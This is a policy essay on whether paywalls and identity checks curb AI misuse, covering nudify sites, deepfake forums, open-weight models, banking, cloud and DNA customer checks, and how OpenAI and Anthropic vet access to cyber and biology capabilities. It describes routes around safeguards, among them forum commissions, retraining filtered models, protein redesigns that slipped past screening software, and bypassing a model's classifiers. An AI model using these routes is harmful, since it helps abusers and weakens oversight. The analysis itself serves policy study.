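Someone who wants a fake nude of a colleague can use many tools other than a mainstream chatbot. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites that produced nude or sexualised versions of uploaded photographs of real people. Together they had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, and the busiest had 9 million. Of the 163 sites that researchers could reach from Britain on 1 April 2026, only two checked that users were adults.

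The 40 million figure probably overstates the number of abusers. One person may visit several sites, and the list includes face-swap tools and general image editors that also have harmless uses. But the count leaves out tools that ordinary search engines don't find.

Most of the sites let new users make a few images for free and then charge for more, from as little as $1 an image. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier research that found prices as low as $0.06. Many sites display the logos of familiar payment companies but send the payment through a cryptocurrency intermediary. Telegram bots often accept Stars, a currency sold through Apple's and Google's app stores.

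Estimates of the market's revenue are rough. In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos examined 85 sites in 2025 for Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, which valued the market at up to $36 million a year. That is at most what 375,000 people would pay for a year of an $8 monthly subscription.

Many abusers are therefore already willing to pay. But most visitors probably aren't, since 375,000 is less than 1% of the 40 million monthly visitors that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted a year later on a longer list of sites. A paywall on a mainstream tool could still turn many people away, but many of them could use a nudifier's free trial instead.

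A paywall can make the nudifier cheaper than the chatbot. Someone who wants three pictures would pay $3 to a nudifier that charges $1 an image, but $8 for a month's chatbot subscription. The nudifier's pictures are also likely to be more explicit than those Grok posted on X, so a victim may be worse off if the abuser switches.

How many people switch also depends on how easily they can find a nudifier. About half of the visits to the ten busiest sites came from people who went there directly, and a quarter came from search engines. Mainstream social networks sent more than 5.7 million visits to nudify tools, including 1.3 million from X. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 25,000 advertisements for nudifiers on Meta's platforms in 2025, and found that X had sold one popular nudifier a blue badge.

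Other companies can therefore reduce displacement by making nudifiers harder to find. In March 2026, simple searches in Apple's and Google's app stores still turned up nudify apps. By June the same searches no longer did, which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue took as a sign that both companies had acted. But the industry has survived earlier enforcement. Ten leading nudifier sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months before. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph* (Patane, 2026) also found that the services kept expanding and adapting in pursuit of profit.

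### A new law and a closed website

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studies forums where people share non-consensual sexual images, before and after two events in spring 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them when victims ask. A week later, MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider dropped it.

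The researchers counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan's Adult Requests board and in the sections for faked or AI-generated images on two pornography forums. 4chan is a lightly moderated forum where most people post anonymously. The researchers did not name the other two forums because publicity might send them visitors. They compared each section with a synthetic control made from other pornographic sections of the same site. The table shows how far each section's average activity after the two events exceeded that of its control.

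| Forum section | Extra posts a week | Extra newly active contributors a week |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, Adult Requests | 3,294 | Unknown, because users are anonymous |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 | 11 |

Two other sections of Website B, for fakes and for celebrities, showed no significant change. The law and the closure did not clearly reduce activity anywhere.

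Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved abuse between platforms, but the evidence that abuse continued is stronger than the evidence that it moved. AI image tools were improving and spreading during those months, which could have increased posts in the AI sections without affecting the sections for ordinary pornography. A synthetic control made from the ordinary sections cannot correct for that trend. On Website A, the increase also began in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to new British rules.

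The size of the increase is another reason for doubt. MrDeepfakes had only 1,880 contributors in its lifetime, but an extra 111 contributors a week on Website A adds up to about 2,550 over the 23 weeks after the vote. That total may count some people twice, because the researchers counted anyone who posted again after a two-month gap as newly active. Some people may also have only watched on MrDeepfakes before they began posting elsewhere. Even so, former MrDeepfakes contributors probably cannot account for all of the growth.

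The history of MrDeepfakes itself provides clearer evidence of displacement. Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in February 2018, and MrDeepfakes launched about a week later. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, report that many of the forum's members moved to the new site. A paywall is a milder change than a ban, since anyone who pays can still use the original tool, and it gives a community less reason to move together.

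### Getting someone else to make the image

People without technical skill can ask a stranger to make an image for them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the opening posts of 1,000 threads on 4chan's Adult Requests board and found that 86.1% were requests for a fake sexual image of a real person. The targets were often girlfriends, wives, co-workers and classmates.

Estimates of how often these requests succeed vary widely. Cui and colleagues collected posts from the same board between 27 January and 8 March 2026 and identified 16,876 requests. Using face-matching software, they found a sexual image of the same person in the same thread for 22.6% of the requests. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) studied a long-running thread on another 4chan board from June to November 2025 and found that 62 of 17,702 requests for an image (0.4%) received one.

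Differences in method explain at least part of the gap. Medeiros and colleagues analysed text without viewing any pictures, and counted only direct replies. Cui and colleagues counted a matching picture anywhere in the thread, even if the poster might not have seen the request. The communities also differed. Members of the thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied were more interested in sharing finished images and teaching one another how to make them.

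By either measure, most requests appear to fail, but asking is free and an abuser can ask again. If each attempt had a 22.6% chance of success, someone who asked five times would have a 72% chance of getting at least one picture.

Cui and colleagues found 61 named accounts that had each posted at least five sexual fakes. Together they had posted 4,981 of the 24,105 fakes in the sample, or about a fifth, and one account had posted 780. Some used their free work to advertise paid commissions on Discord or Telegram. A person who can't pass an AI company's identity check could hire one of them, and the company would never know about that person.

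Skilled members also teach others. Medeiros and colleagues identified 71 named users who started sharing generated images after first taking part in other ways. Before they started sharing, 40 of them had exchanged messages with a member who gave technical help. This help may have led some of them to create images, but people who already wanted to learn were also more likely to seek it. More than 95% of posts were anonymous, so these 71 users may not be typical.

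### What followed Civitai's ban

Civitai is a website where people share AI image models and LoRAs, small add-on files that can teach a model to draw a particular person. In May 2025 it banned content depicting real people. The ban applied to all users, so it did not depend on knowing who they were.

Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of models, LoRAs and similar resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August, and suggest that sharing may have moved there from Civitai. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they cannot show how often people mentioned such resources before it. The ban did make abuse harder for at least one member, who complained in July that they could not find LoRAs for two celebrities and that people now had to make private ones.

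Models removed from Civitai could remain available elsewhere. Cui and colleagues followed links from 4chan to 1,451 sexual models, nearly all of them on one archive site. Of the models on that site, 63% had disappeared at least once from where they were first published, usually Civitai or the model host Hugging Face, but people could still download them from the archive. The archive limits what Civitai's ban can achieve, but relying so heavily on one site may also make the collection vulnerable to enforcement.

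The ban probably protects celebrities more than classmates. Of the sexual LoRAs made to depict a particular person, 98.6% targeted female celebrities. Earlier methods needed about 20 photographs of a person, but newer tools can work from one, so an abuser no longer needs a LoRA of the victim. In the images and videos that Cui and colleagues collected, 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities.

### How far open-weight models weaken a paywall or identity check

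Most of the tools that Cui and colleagues could identify were open-weight models. Detection software attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family, another 15.3% to Flux, and 66.5% of the videos to Wan. These figures leave out photographs in which only the clothing had changed, because the software could not reliably identify the model used to edit them.

Nobody can put a paywall or an identity check on a model that is already on someone's computer. Running one still takes equipment and patience. Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image model, needs a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Wan 2.1, a video model, needs 24 gigabytes, which Cui and colleagues consider out of reach for many users. A guide that circulated on 4chan walked beginners through the installation and explained how to cut the time it takes to make a Wan video from 50 minutes to 5.

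A rough calculation shows that these barriers can preserve much of a paywall's effect even when open-weight models are available. Suppose a paywall turns away 100 people, of whom 10 have the equipment and patience to run an open model themselves, and the other 90 each ask for an image once on a forum. At the 22.6% success rate, about 20 of the 90 would get one, so open models would replace the original tool for about 30 of the 100 people. At the 0.4% rate, the total would be about 10. The number of people able to run a model themselves is invented for this example.

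Nudifier sites weaken this protection because they need neither equipment nor skill. The paywall achieves less if more of the 90 are willing to use one. Poor image quality doesn't offer much protection either, because a fake nude can humiliate someone as long as the face is recognisable. For harder tasks, such as finding new software flaws, an abuser may lose much more by switching to a weaker model, so restricting access to the strongest one could achieve more.

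The developer of an open-weight model can also limit the model's capabilities before release by removing harmful material from its training data. This safeguard does not depend on knowing who the user is, so a stolen passport or a borrowed account cannot bypass it.

However, users may be able to restore what a developer has removed if they train the model further. Wan's developers say they filtered inappropriate material out of its training data, but people have since adapted the model to make sexual videos, and it became the main video model on the 4chan board. Removing material can still make abuse slower and more expensive, but for a dual-use skill such as finding software flaws, it also makes the model less useful to defenders.

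### Abuse that would not otherwise happen

A convenient tool can lead people to commit abuse they would not otherwise have committed, whereas displacement assumes that they already want to and are only choosing a tool. Free trials of nudifiers were available long before Grok posted millions of sexualised images in January 2026, and most people who used Grok this way could probably have used one. Many may never have thought of making such images until they saw other users doing it on X.

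Making these images with Grok took a single reply. Grok also gave them an audience because, as Ding and colleagues point out, it posted them directly in X's comment section. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that public humiliation was a common motive for making these images, and that people posted them publicly to do as much harm as possible and attract others.

If convenience and an audience led to much of the abuse on X, removing them would drive fewer abusers to other tools than the size of the nudifier market suggests. People who joined in because it was easy and others were doing it would have little reason to look for a substitute. The American age-verification laws provide some support for this, since half of the hours that complying sites lost did not move to other pornography sites, even though free alternatives were easy to find.

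Daily traffic to nudifiers would be a better test. If Grok had mainly attracted nudifiers' existing users, visits to nudifiers should have fallen in early January 2026 and recovered once X restricted the feature. If most of Grok's users were new to this kind of abuse, visits should have changed little in early January. A jump after the restrictions would then mean that some of them had moved to nudifiers.

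Convenient tools attract committed abusers too. In the 4chan thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied, Grok accounted for 12.9% of all mentions of models, slightly more than Stable Diffusion's 11.7%, even though members had guides to running models themselves. These members know what else they can use if Grok blocks them, so the people who do the most harm are probably also the most likely to move to other tools.

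With a paywall, subscribers still have both a convenient tool and an audience. X could have had Grok send edited photographs privately to the person who asked for them, which would have removed the audience for everyone without checking identities or payment cards.

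## What can be learned from customer checks in banking, cloud computing and DNA synthesis?

Banks have checked their customers for decades, but field tests suggest that these checks work much less well than people who want similar ones for AI often assume. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, proposes that companies that rent out computing power check their customers, and calls this "a natural extension of its success in finance". When researchers asked thousands of firms to set up companies that nobody could trace, 22% of the firms that replied wanted no identity document.

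### How a bank checks a customer

Know-your-customer rules require a bank to do much more than look at a passport. When a furniture importer wants to open an account, for example, the bank follows a five-step process.

1. The bank identifies the company and the person opening the account, and looks for both on government lists of sanctioned people and organisations.
2. It finds the real or "beneficial" owners. If someone owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of the importer, they indirectly own 30% of the importer, although their name may not appear in its papers. American rules generally set the threshold at 25%, so the bank would have to identify them.
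3. It rates the customer's risk, based on factors such as the countries it trades with, and asks riskier customers for more evidence, such as proof of where their money came from.
4. It monitors payments. If the importer expected to receive $50,000 a month and $2 million arrives from a country where it has no business, software raises an alert and an employee investigates.
5. If the employee finds no innocent explanation, the bank reports the payment to the authorities without telling the customer.

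Checking a customer's ID is only the first of the five steps, and a money launderer with a genuine passport will pass it. Feldman, Feldman and Anton argue in *Know Your Scientist* (2026) that identification and monitoring depend on each other. A bank needs to monitor payments to notice gradual misuse, and it needs to check identities to tell who is responsible. An AI company that asks for a passport at sign-up but ignores what the user does afterwards has copied only the first step.

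### Asking for an untraceable company

The second step is hardest when the customer is a shell company, which has no real business but can own property and hold a bank account. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, says that firms selling shell companies must establish who their customers are. *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2015) tested whether firms did so.

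According to Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, the researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 180 countries. Each email asked for a confidential company, and most asked which identity documents the firm would need. The researchers randomly varied the customer's apparent background to test how firms responded to risk. They counted a firm as fully compliant if it required certified photo ID, and as partly compliant if it accepted an uncertified copy.

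About 60% of the emails received no reply. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for certified ID, including the 22% that asked for no ID at all. The table shows how firms outside the United States responded to four kinds of customer. The remaining firms refused the business or accepted uncertified ID.

| Customer's apparent profile | Emails | No ID required | Certified ID required | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
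| From a rich country with little corruption | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Works in government procurement in a corrupt country | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Possible link to terrorism | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Offers extra money for confidentiality | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

A customer who looked like a corrupt official and one who looked harmless would each need between 11 and 12 emails on average to obtain an untraceable company. A customer who looked like a possible terrorist financier would need more than 18.

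Zimmerman describes terrorism as the only risk signal that improved compliance outside the United States. Firms were more likely to ignore customers who showed this signal, but no more likely to ask them for certified ID. Ignoring a customer prevents that sale, but it does not warn anyone else about them.

*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that offering firms extra money reduced compliance. Fewer firms asked for certified ID, as the table shows, but fewer also offered a company without any ID, so the offer didn't make it easier to buy a company anonymously.

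Whether firms that sell companies required ID depended more on the firm's location than on the customer's profile. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that a customer would need to approach more than 25 firms in offshore financial centres to find one that required no ID, but only about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Most American firms did not reply, but 274 of the 660 that did were willing to sell a company without ID.

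The researchers recorded what firms offered by email, so some firms might have asked for documents before completing the sale. Even so, a customer could easily find firms that seemed willing to break the rules.

Findley and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020–21 with about 5,400 approaches. Full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6% of all approaches, and a customer needed about 10 emails, down from 11, to find a firm that required no ID. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so the decline may not be real, but there was no sign of improvement after a decade of new rules.

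Some of those rules created public registers of company owners, but nobody checked what people entered. The British register included a "Mr Jesus Christ" who lived in "Heaven". A box where AI users declare their employer or purpose has the same weakness if nobody checks the answer.

Banks also paid little attention to risk, although they face stricter supervision than many of the firms that sell shell companies. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) used shell companies to request accounts from internationally connected banks around the world. The banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike, and the amount of money on offer made little difference. The researchers suggest that banks follow routines instead of assessing each customer.

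### How much criminal money do the rules stop?

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) estimated that anti-money laundering policy has an effect of less than 0.1% on criminal finances, and that banks and other businesses spend more than $100 on compliance for every dollar authorities recover.

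Both estimates depend on a guess at how much criminal money exists, and both leave out deterrence. If criminals launder $1,000 and the authorities recover $1, the recovery rate is 0.1%, even if the rules prevented criminals from making another $1,000. A low recovery rate therefore doesn't prove that the rules are useless, although it gives no reason to call them a success.

Some of the system's own leaders have been critical. David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, said in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate". Marcus Pleyer, then its president, complained in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers merely ticked boxes. Feldman and colleagues, however, argue that customer checks and monitoring make illicit finance easier to detect, trace and disrupt. That can be true even if the checks stop only a small share of illicit finance.

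The rules themselves may have some effect. Findley and colleagues compared countries' laws in 2010 with firms' behavior in the first experiment, and found that firms complied more where laws were stricter. But the laws accounted for only 17% of the variation in compliance. Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle, because firms in poor countries tended to comply better than firms in rich ones.

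### Checking who rents computing power

Cloud companies rent out computers that customers use over the internet. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require these companies to identify customers who rent enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI models. The companies would also keep records and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

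The proposal had practical advantages. Cloud companies already measure use for billing, so they could tell when a customer crossed the threshold without reading the customer's data. They could also cut off access at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip after export. The great majority of customers would fall below the threshold and be unaffected.

The same threshold makes the proposal nearly irrelevant to most of the abuse described in earlier sections. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but a downloaded image generator can run on one. Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with the development of powerful models, and their proposal does not cover the everyday use of those models.

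In January 2024, the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained certain large AI models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* adds that the checks would have covered foreign owners of at least 25% of a customer, much as banks' checks do. Resellers would have needed similar programmes, since a customer could otherwise avoid the check by renting through a middleman.

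The draft rule carried out two presidential orders, from January 2021 and October 2023, according to Crowell & Moring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the 2023 order as already imposing the duties on cloud companies, but they would have taken effect only under a final rule. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

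In November 2026 the department took a narrower approach. American export controls had long restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but they did not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in another country (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on a bill to close this gap, estimates that rented chips could increase China's supply of advanced computing power by at least 60% in 2026. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026), but it was still waiting for a Senate vote on 30 July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026).

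The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

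Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip power, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that share work through a network count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work between buildings. Operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

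This rule applies to far fewer customers than the 2024 draft. It also depends on where a company and its parent are based, which is easier to establish than their intentions, although shell companies may hide this.

It is too early to know whether the rule works. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers access control by cloud companies highly feasible, but notes that customers can move to countries with weaker rules or use their own machines. *Beyond Training* cites a similar argument that capable open-weight models weaken any scheme that depends on a few cloud companies.

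Watching for suspicious patterns of computer use may not solve the problem either. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), searching for software flaws with AI may take unusually large amounts of computing power, but it is uncertain whether a cloud company would notice. The paper also notes privacy objections to know-your-customer checks in cloud computing.

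### Screening DNA orders

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company that manufactures the DNA. Careful suppliers check both the order and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it finds a match, an employee can ask who the customer is, where they work and why they need the DNA. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of an influenza virus, so a match alone does not justify refusing the order.

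DNA synthesis companies use software to screen the ordered sequence and employees to check the customer, because neither check is enough alone. The software can detect part of a toxin gene but can't tell whether a vaccine researcher or an attacker ordered it. An employee who knows only that the customer works at a university wouldn't know the gene was in the order. The supplier also makes a physical product, which it can hold until somebody has finished the check.

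An experiment made public in 2024 exposed serious gaps in DNA suppliers' checks. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Selling the fragments was legal, and assembling a working virus takes considerable skill. But an attacker could split an order among suppliers so that none of them saw the whole.

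Under the US government's 2024 framework, DNA suppliers were to screen orders and verify customers. The framework relied mainly on research funding, as laboratories that received federal money were to buy only from suppliers that followed it. It did not cover customers without federal grants who found a supplier that did not screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, and Feldman and colleagues report that his administration has proposed broader screening and stronger enforcement. Britain's 2024 guidance was voluntary.

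### Asking institutions to vouch for scientists

Feldman and colleagues want to check users earlier, when a scientist uses AI to design a protein or gene. Their scheme has three tiers.

In one arrangement, scientists apply for access to an AI tool through their university, company or hospital. The institution confirms who they are and what they want to do. The organisation that runs the tool decides which institutions to trust, and requires more trustworthy ones for more dangerous tools. An independent researcher would have to find an institution to sponsor them.

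The second tier screens the tool's outputs for similarities to known pathogens and other hazards. If someone developing an influenza vaccine generates a sequence like a viral protein, a reviewer can let the work continue, but would investigate the same output more closely if the user had said they were studying mitochondria, the parts of cells that produce energy. The third tier checks for suspicious patterns over weeks or months, and a person makes any decision to suspend access.

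Users who misuse the tool would lose access, and institutions that repeatedly vouched for such users could lose it too. The companies running the tools would share lists of banned users so that someone banned from one tool could not move to another.

The scheme assumes that content filters suit biology poorly, and Feldman and colleagues give two main reasons for this. A similarity search cannot detect a harmful design that resembles nothing in the database, and no software can reliably predict from a sequence whether a new protein will be dangerous.

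In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that they looked different to screening software but might still work. Some programs missed many of the redesigned versions. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of those most likely to work. The test relied on computer predictions of which proteins would work, and all the designs started from proteins already known to be dangerous. The results suggest that developers can improve screening software considerably, but not that it can catch entirely new threats.

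An attacker would probably find an entirely new weapon much harder to make, since even legitimate users need laboratory tests to find out whether AI designs work. Filters are therefore weakest against the attack that requires the most skill. The scheme also uses these filters in its second tier, where a false alarm leads to a conversation instead of an automatic refusal. The evidence is stronger for using customer checks alongside filters than for using them instead of filters.

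The argument for customer checks is also weaker for image generators, because an image filter can recognise a nude picture far more reliably than biological software can recognise a new toxin.

Institutions know their scientists better than an AI company does, but a university may hesitate to refuse a prominent professor, and the threat of losing access for everyone could discourage it from reporting misuse. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that states could set up front institutions and that a genuine scientist could misuse the tools slowly and carefully. They point to banking as evidence that investigators can find the people behind complicated ownership structures, but the shell-company experiments suggest that many of the firms that create those structures don't try to find out who is behind them.

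Because open-weight models escape the scheme, Feldman and colleagues would keep the most dangerous biological tools on controlled servers.

### When customer checks are most likely to work

No study has compared customer checks across these industries, but their experience suggests that checks work better when customers are few, transactions are valuable, information is shared and lax firms face penalties.

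The more customers a company has, the less attention it can give each one. Suppose a company's checks wrongly flag one customer in 1,000, and a proper investigation takes a working day. A DNA supplier with 10,000 customers would wrongly flag 10 people, and one employee could investigate them all in two weeks. A chatbot company with 500 million users would wrongly flag 500,000, enough to occupy more than 2,000 employees for a year.

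The value of the transaction determines how much checking a company can afford. If verifying a customer costs $20, that adds 1% to a $2,000 DNA order but is two and a half times the price of an $8 monthly chatbot subscription. A chatbot company will therefore prefer cheap automated checks, which are easier to pass with someone else's face or documents.

Firms should share information about suspicious customers because a customer refused by one firm can try another. If each email has an 8.7% chance of finding a firm that will sell an untraceable company, as in the first round of the shell-company experiment, 25 emails give about a 90% chance of success. Warnings between firms would make later attempts harder. DNA suppliers could similarly combine their records to notice an order that someone had split between them. AI companies could also share lists of banned users, which would reduce privacy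 somewhat, but this would not affect nudifier sites that ignore the lists.

Firms also have to find the penalties credible. When the researchers wrote in their emails that the US tax authority enforced the disclosure rules, the share of American firms that offered a company without ID fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. The statement was false, according to Sharman (2014) in *Global Shell Games*, but the firms evidently took it seriously. Mentioning legal penalties in emails to firms in other countries had little effect. Zimmerman concludes that compliance is highest where governments regulate and audit the firms. A regulator could similarly send AI companies fake customers with suspicious stories and penalise the companies that approve them.

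A general-purpose chatbot meets few of these conditions, because it has a huge number of users who each pay little or nothing. A company can come closer to meeting the conditions by leaving the ordinary chatbot open and checking only the people who want a particularly dangerous capability. If 10,000 biologists apply for a version with fewer restrictions, the company can afford to call their employers and review how they use it. Several AI labs have taken this approach with their most capable models.

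## How do AI labs decide who may use their riskiest capabilities?

OpenAI and Anthropic leave their ordinary chatbots open to almost anyone, but they vet people who want help with hacking or advanced biology. Applicants may have to show a passport, log in with a physical security key or prove that they have done similar work before. Approved applicants face fewer refusals than other users.

### Why the same request can be harmless or dangerous

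A tester whom a hospital has hired to break into its network may ask a model for the same program as a criminal who wants to extort the hospital. Anthropic divides requests about cybersecurity into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers much more than defenders.
- High-risk dual use is everyday work for security professionals that imitates an attack, such as writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw.
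- Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other models can already find.
- Benign uses include installing security updates and fixing known flaws.

For high-risk dual-use work, Anthropic thinks the difference between legitimate and harmful use lies in who is doing the work and who authorised it. The request itself rarely shows either, and an attacker can falsely claim to have permission.

A lab that knows nothing about its users has to give them all the same answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people ask for an exploit and ten of them are attackers. If the lab refuses everyone, it stops the ten attackers but also turns away 990 defenders. If it vets them all, it might approve 900 defenders and refuse nine attackers. The tenth attacker would get help that a blanket refusal would have withheld, but vetting can be worthwhile without being perfect.

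When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it relied heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. It initially set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. It expected to block high-risk dual-use work until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

### OpenAI's organisation check

OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025 for developers who wanted to use its most advanced models. Verification required a government ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This made it harder for banned developers to replace their accounts, because they had to wait up to three months or use another person's ID.

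OpenAI now has separate checks for people and businesses, and some products require both. It may also screen a business for legal and other risks. Anyone who fails keeps the access they already had. Passing is only one condition of access, and the riskiest capabilities require a separate review.

### Daybreak's two tiers

OpenAI launched one such review, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. It has two access tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Daybreak Red adds advanced security tests, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

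The table shows what each tier changes.

| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard refusals | Standard refusals, with some exceptions | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard refusals | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals |
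| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a further approval |

OpenAI thus weighs its trust in the user against the model's capability. An attacker who gets into the Blue tier faces fewer refusals from somewhat older models, but GPT-6.2 Astra remains as restricted for them as for everyone else.

Applicants describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they want to do. OpenAI considers their identity, the risks, the intended use and how much they could contribute to cybersecurity more widely. Individuals need a paid plan, but neither a purchase nor a contract guarantees approval. Under X's paywall, by contrast, anyone who paid could use Grok's image tool.

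Individuals also have to pass an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity-checking company Persona runs this check, which uses a government ID and signals such as the security of the user's device.

An identity check at enrolment does not prevent somebody else from using the account later, so OpenAI also required existing individual members to register a hardware security key by 1 October 2026. The key is a small device that stores a secret code and never reveals it. When the user logs in, OpenAI's website sends the device a new challenge, and the device produces a signature that only its secret code could have made. A thief who has the password still can't log in without the device.

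A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify, because the user could copy it to another device. Anyone who removes their last qualifying key can lose their approval and may have to verify their identity again. A verified user could still lend the key to a friend.

After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI withdrew its approval of the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

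### What OpenAI still restricts after approval

Approved users still face restrictions. Daybreak is off by default, so they have to switch it on before making a request. OpenAI may still block a request that looks high-risk or too ambiguous, or send it to another model. The model may also refuse. Users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell access or build it into a product for their own customers.

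OpenAI doesn't automatically let approved customers opt out of data storage. An organisation with a separate agreement that OpenAI will keep none of its data must set up an additional safety process before using GPT-6 Cyber. The organisation can also use the model only from approved internet addresses, so a stolen password would be less useful to someone elsewhere.

OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and it uses them alongside its other safeguards.

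### When Anthropic asks for an ID

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026. It may ask when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. These triggers are broad, so an ordinary user cannot easily predict whether they will be asked. Persona collects and holds the user's ID and selfie, but Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can look at them when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

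Anthropic's new privacy policy took effect on 8 July. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that it allows the company to request an ID, a selfie and a "facial geometry template" (a set of measurements for matching a face). Michael Aciman, a spokesperson, said this applied to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and would let them appeal instead of losing their accounts.

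For users whose accounts have been flagged, passing the identity check restores or preserves ordinary access but does not unlock anything more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a similar check for people who have lost access for trying to get round safeguards. Checking only flagged accounts spares most users the trouble. An ID can help show that a flagged account belongs to a real person and is not one of many fakes, but it cannot show that the flagged request was innocent.

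### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells its most capable model as two products, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to users Anthropic has approved.

When Fable's safeguards stop a request, a less capable model may answer it instead. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes how the September version worked. Anyone could use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in software, but it passed requests for exploits or break-in tests to Anthropic's less capable Opus models, which have their own cyber safeguards.

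This arrangement lets the public use the strongest model for ordinary programming, science and office work. But the public product still has the dangerous abilities, so someone who gets past Fable's classifiers could reach some of the abilities that Anthropic reserves for Mythos customers, without showing an ID or naming an employer. If Anthropic had trained the public model without those abilities, an attacker would gain much less by bypassing its filters, but the model might also be worse at ordinary programming.

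### Anthropic's three tiers for security work

Organisations and individuals can apply for fewer cyber restrictions through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Since October 2026 the program has had three tiers (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*), all of which require a paid account.

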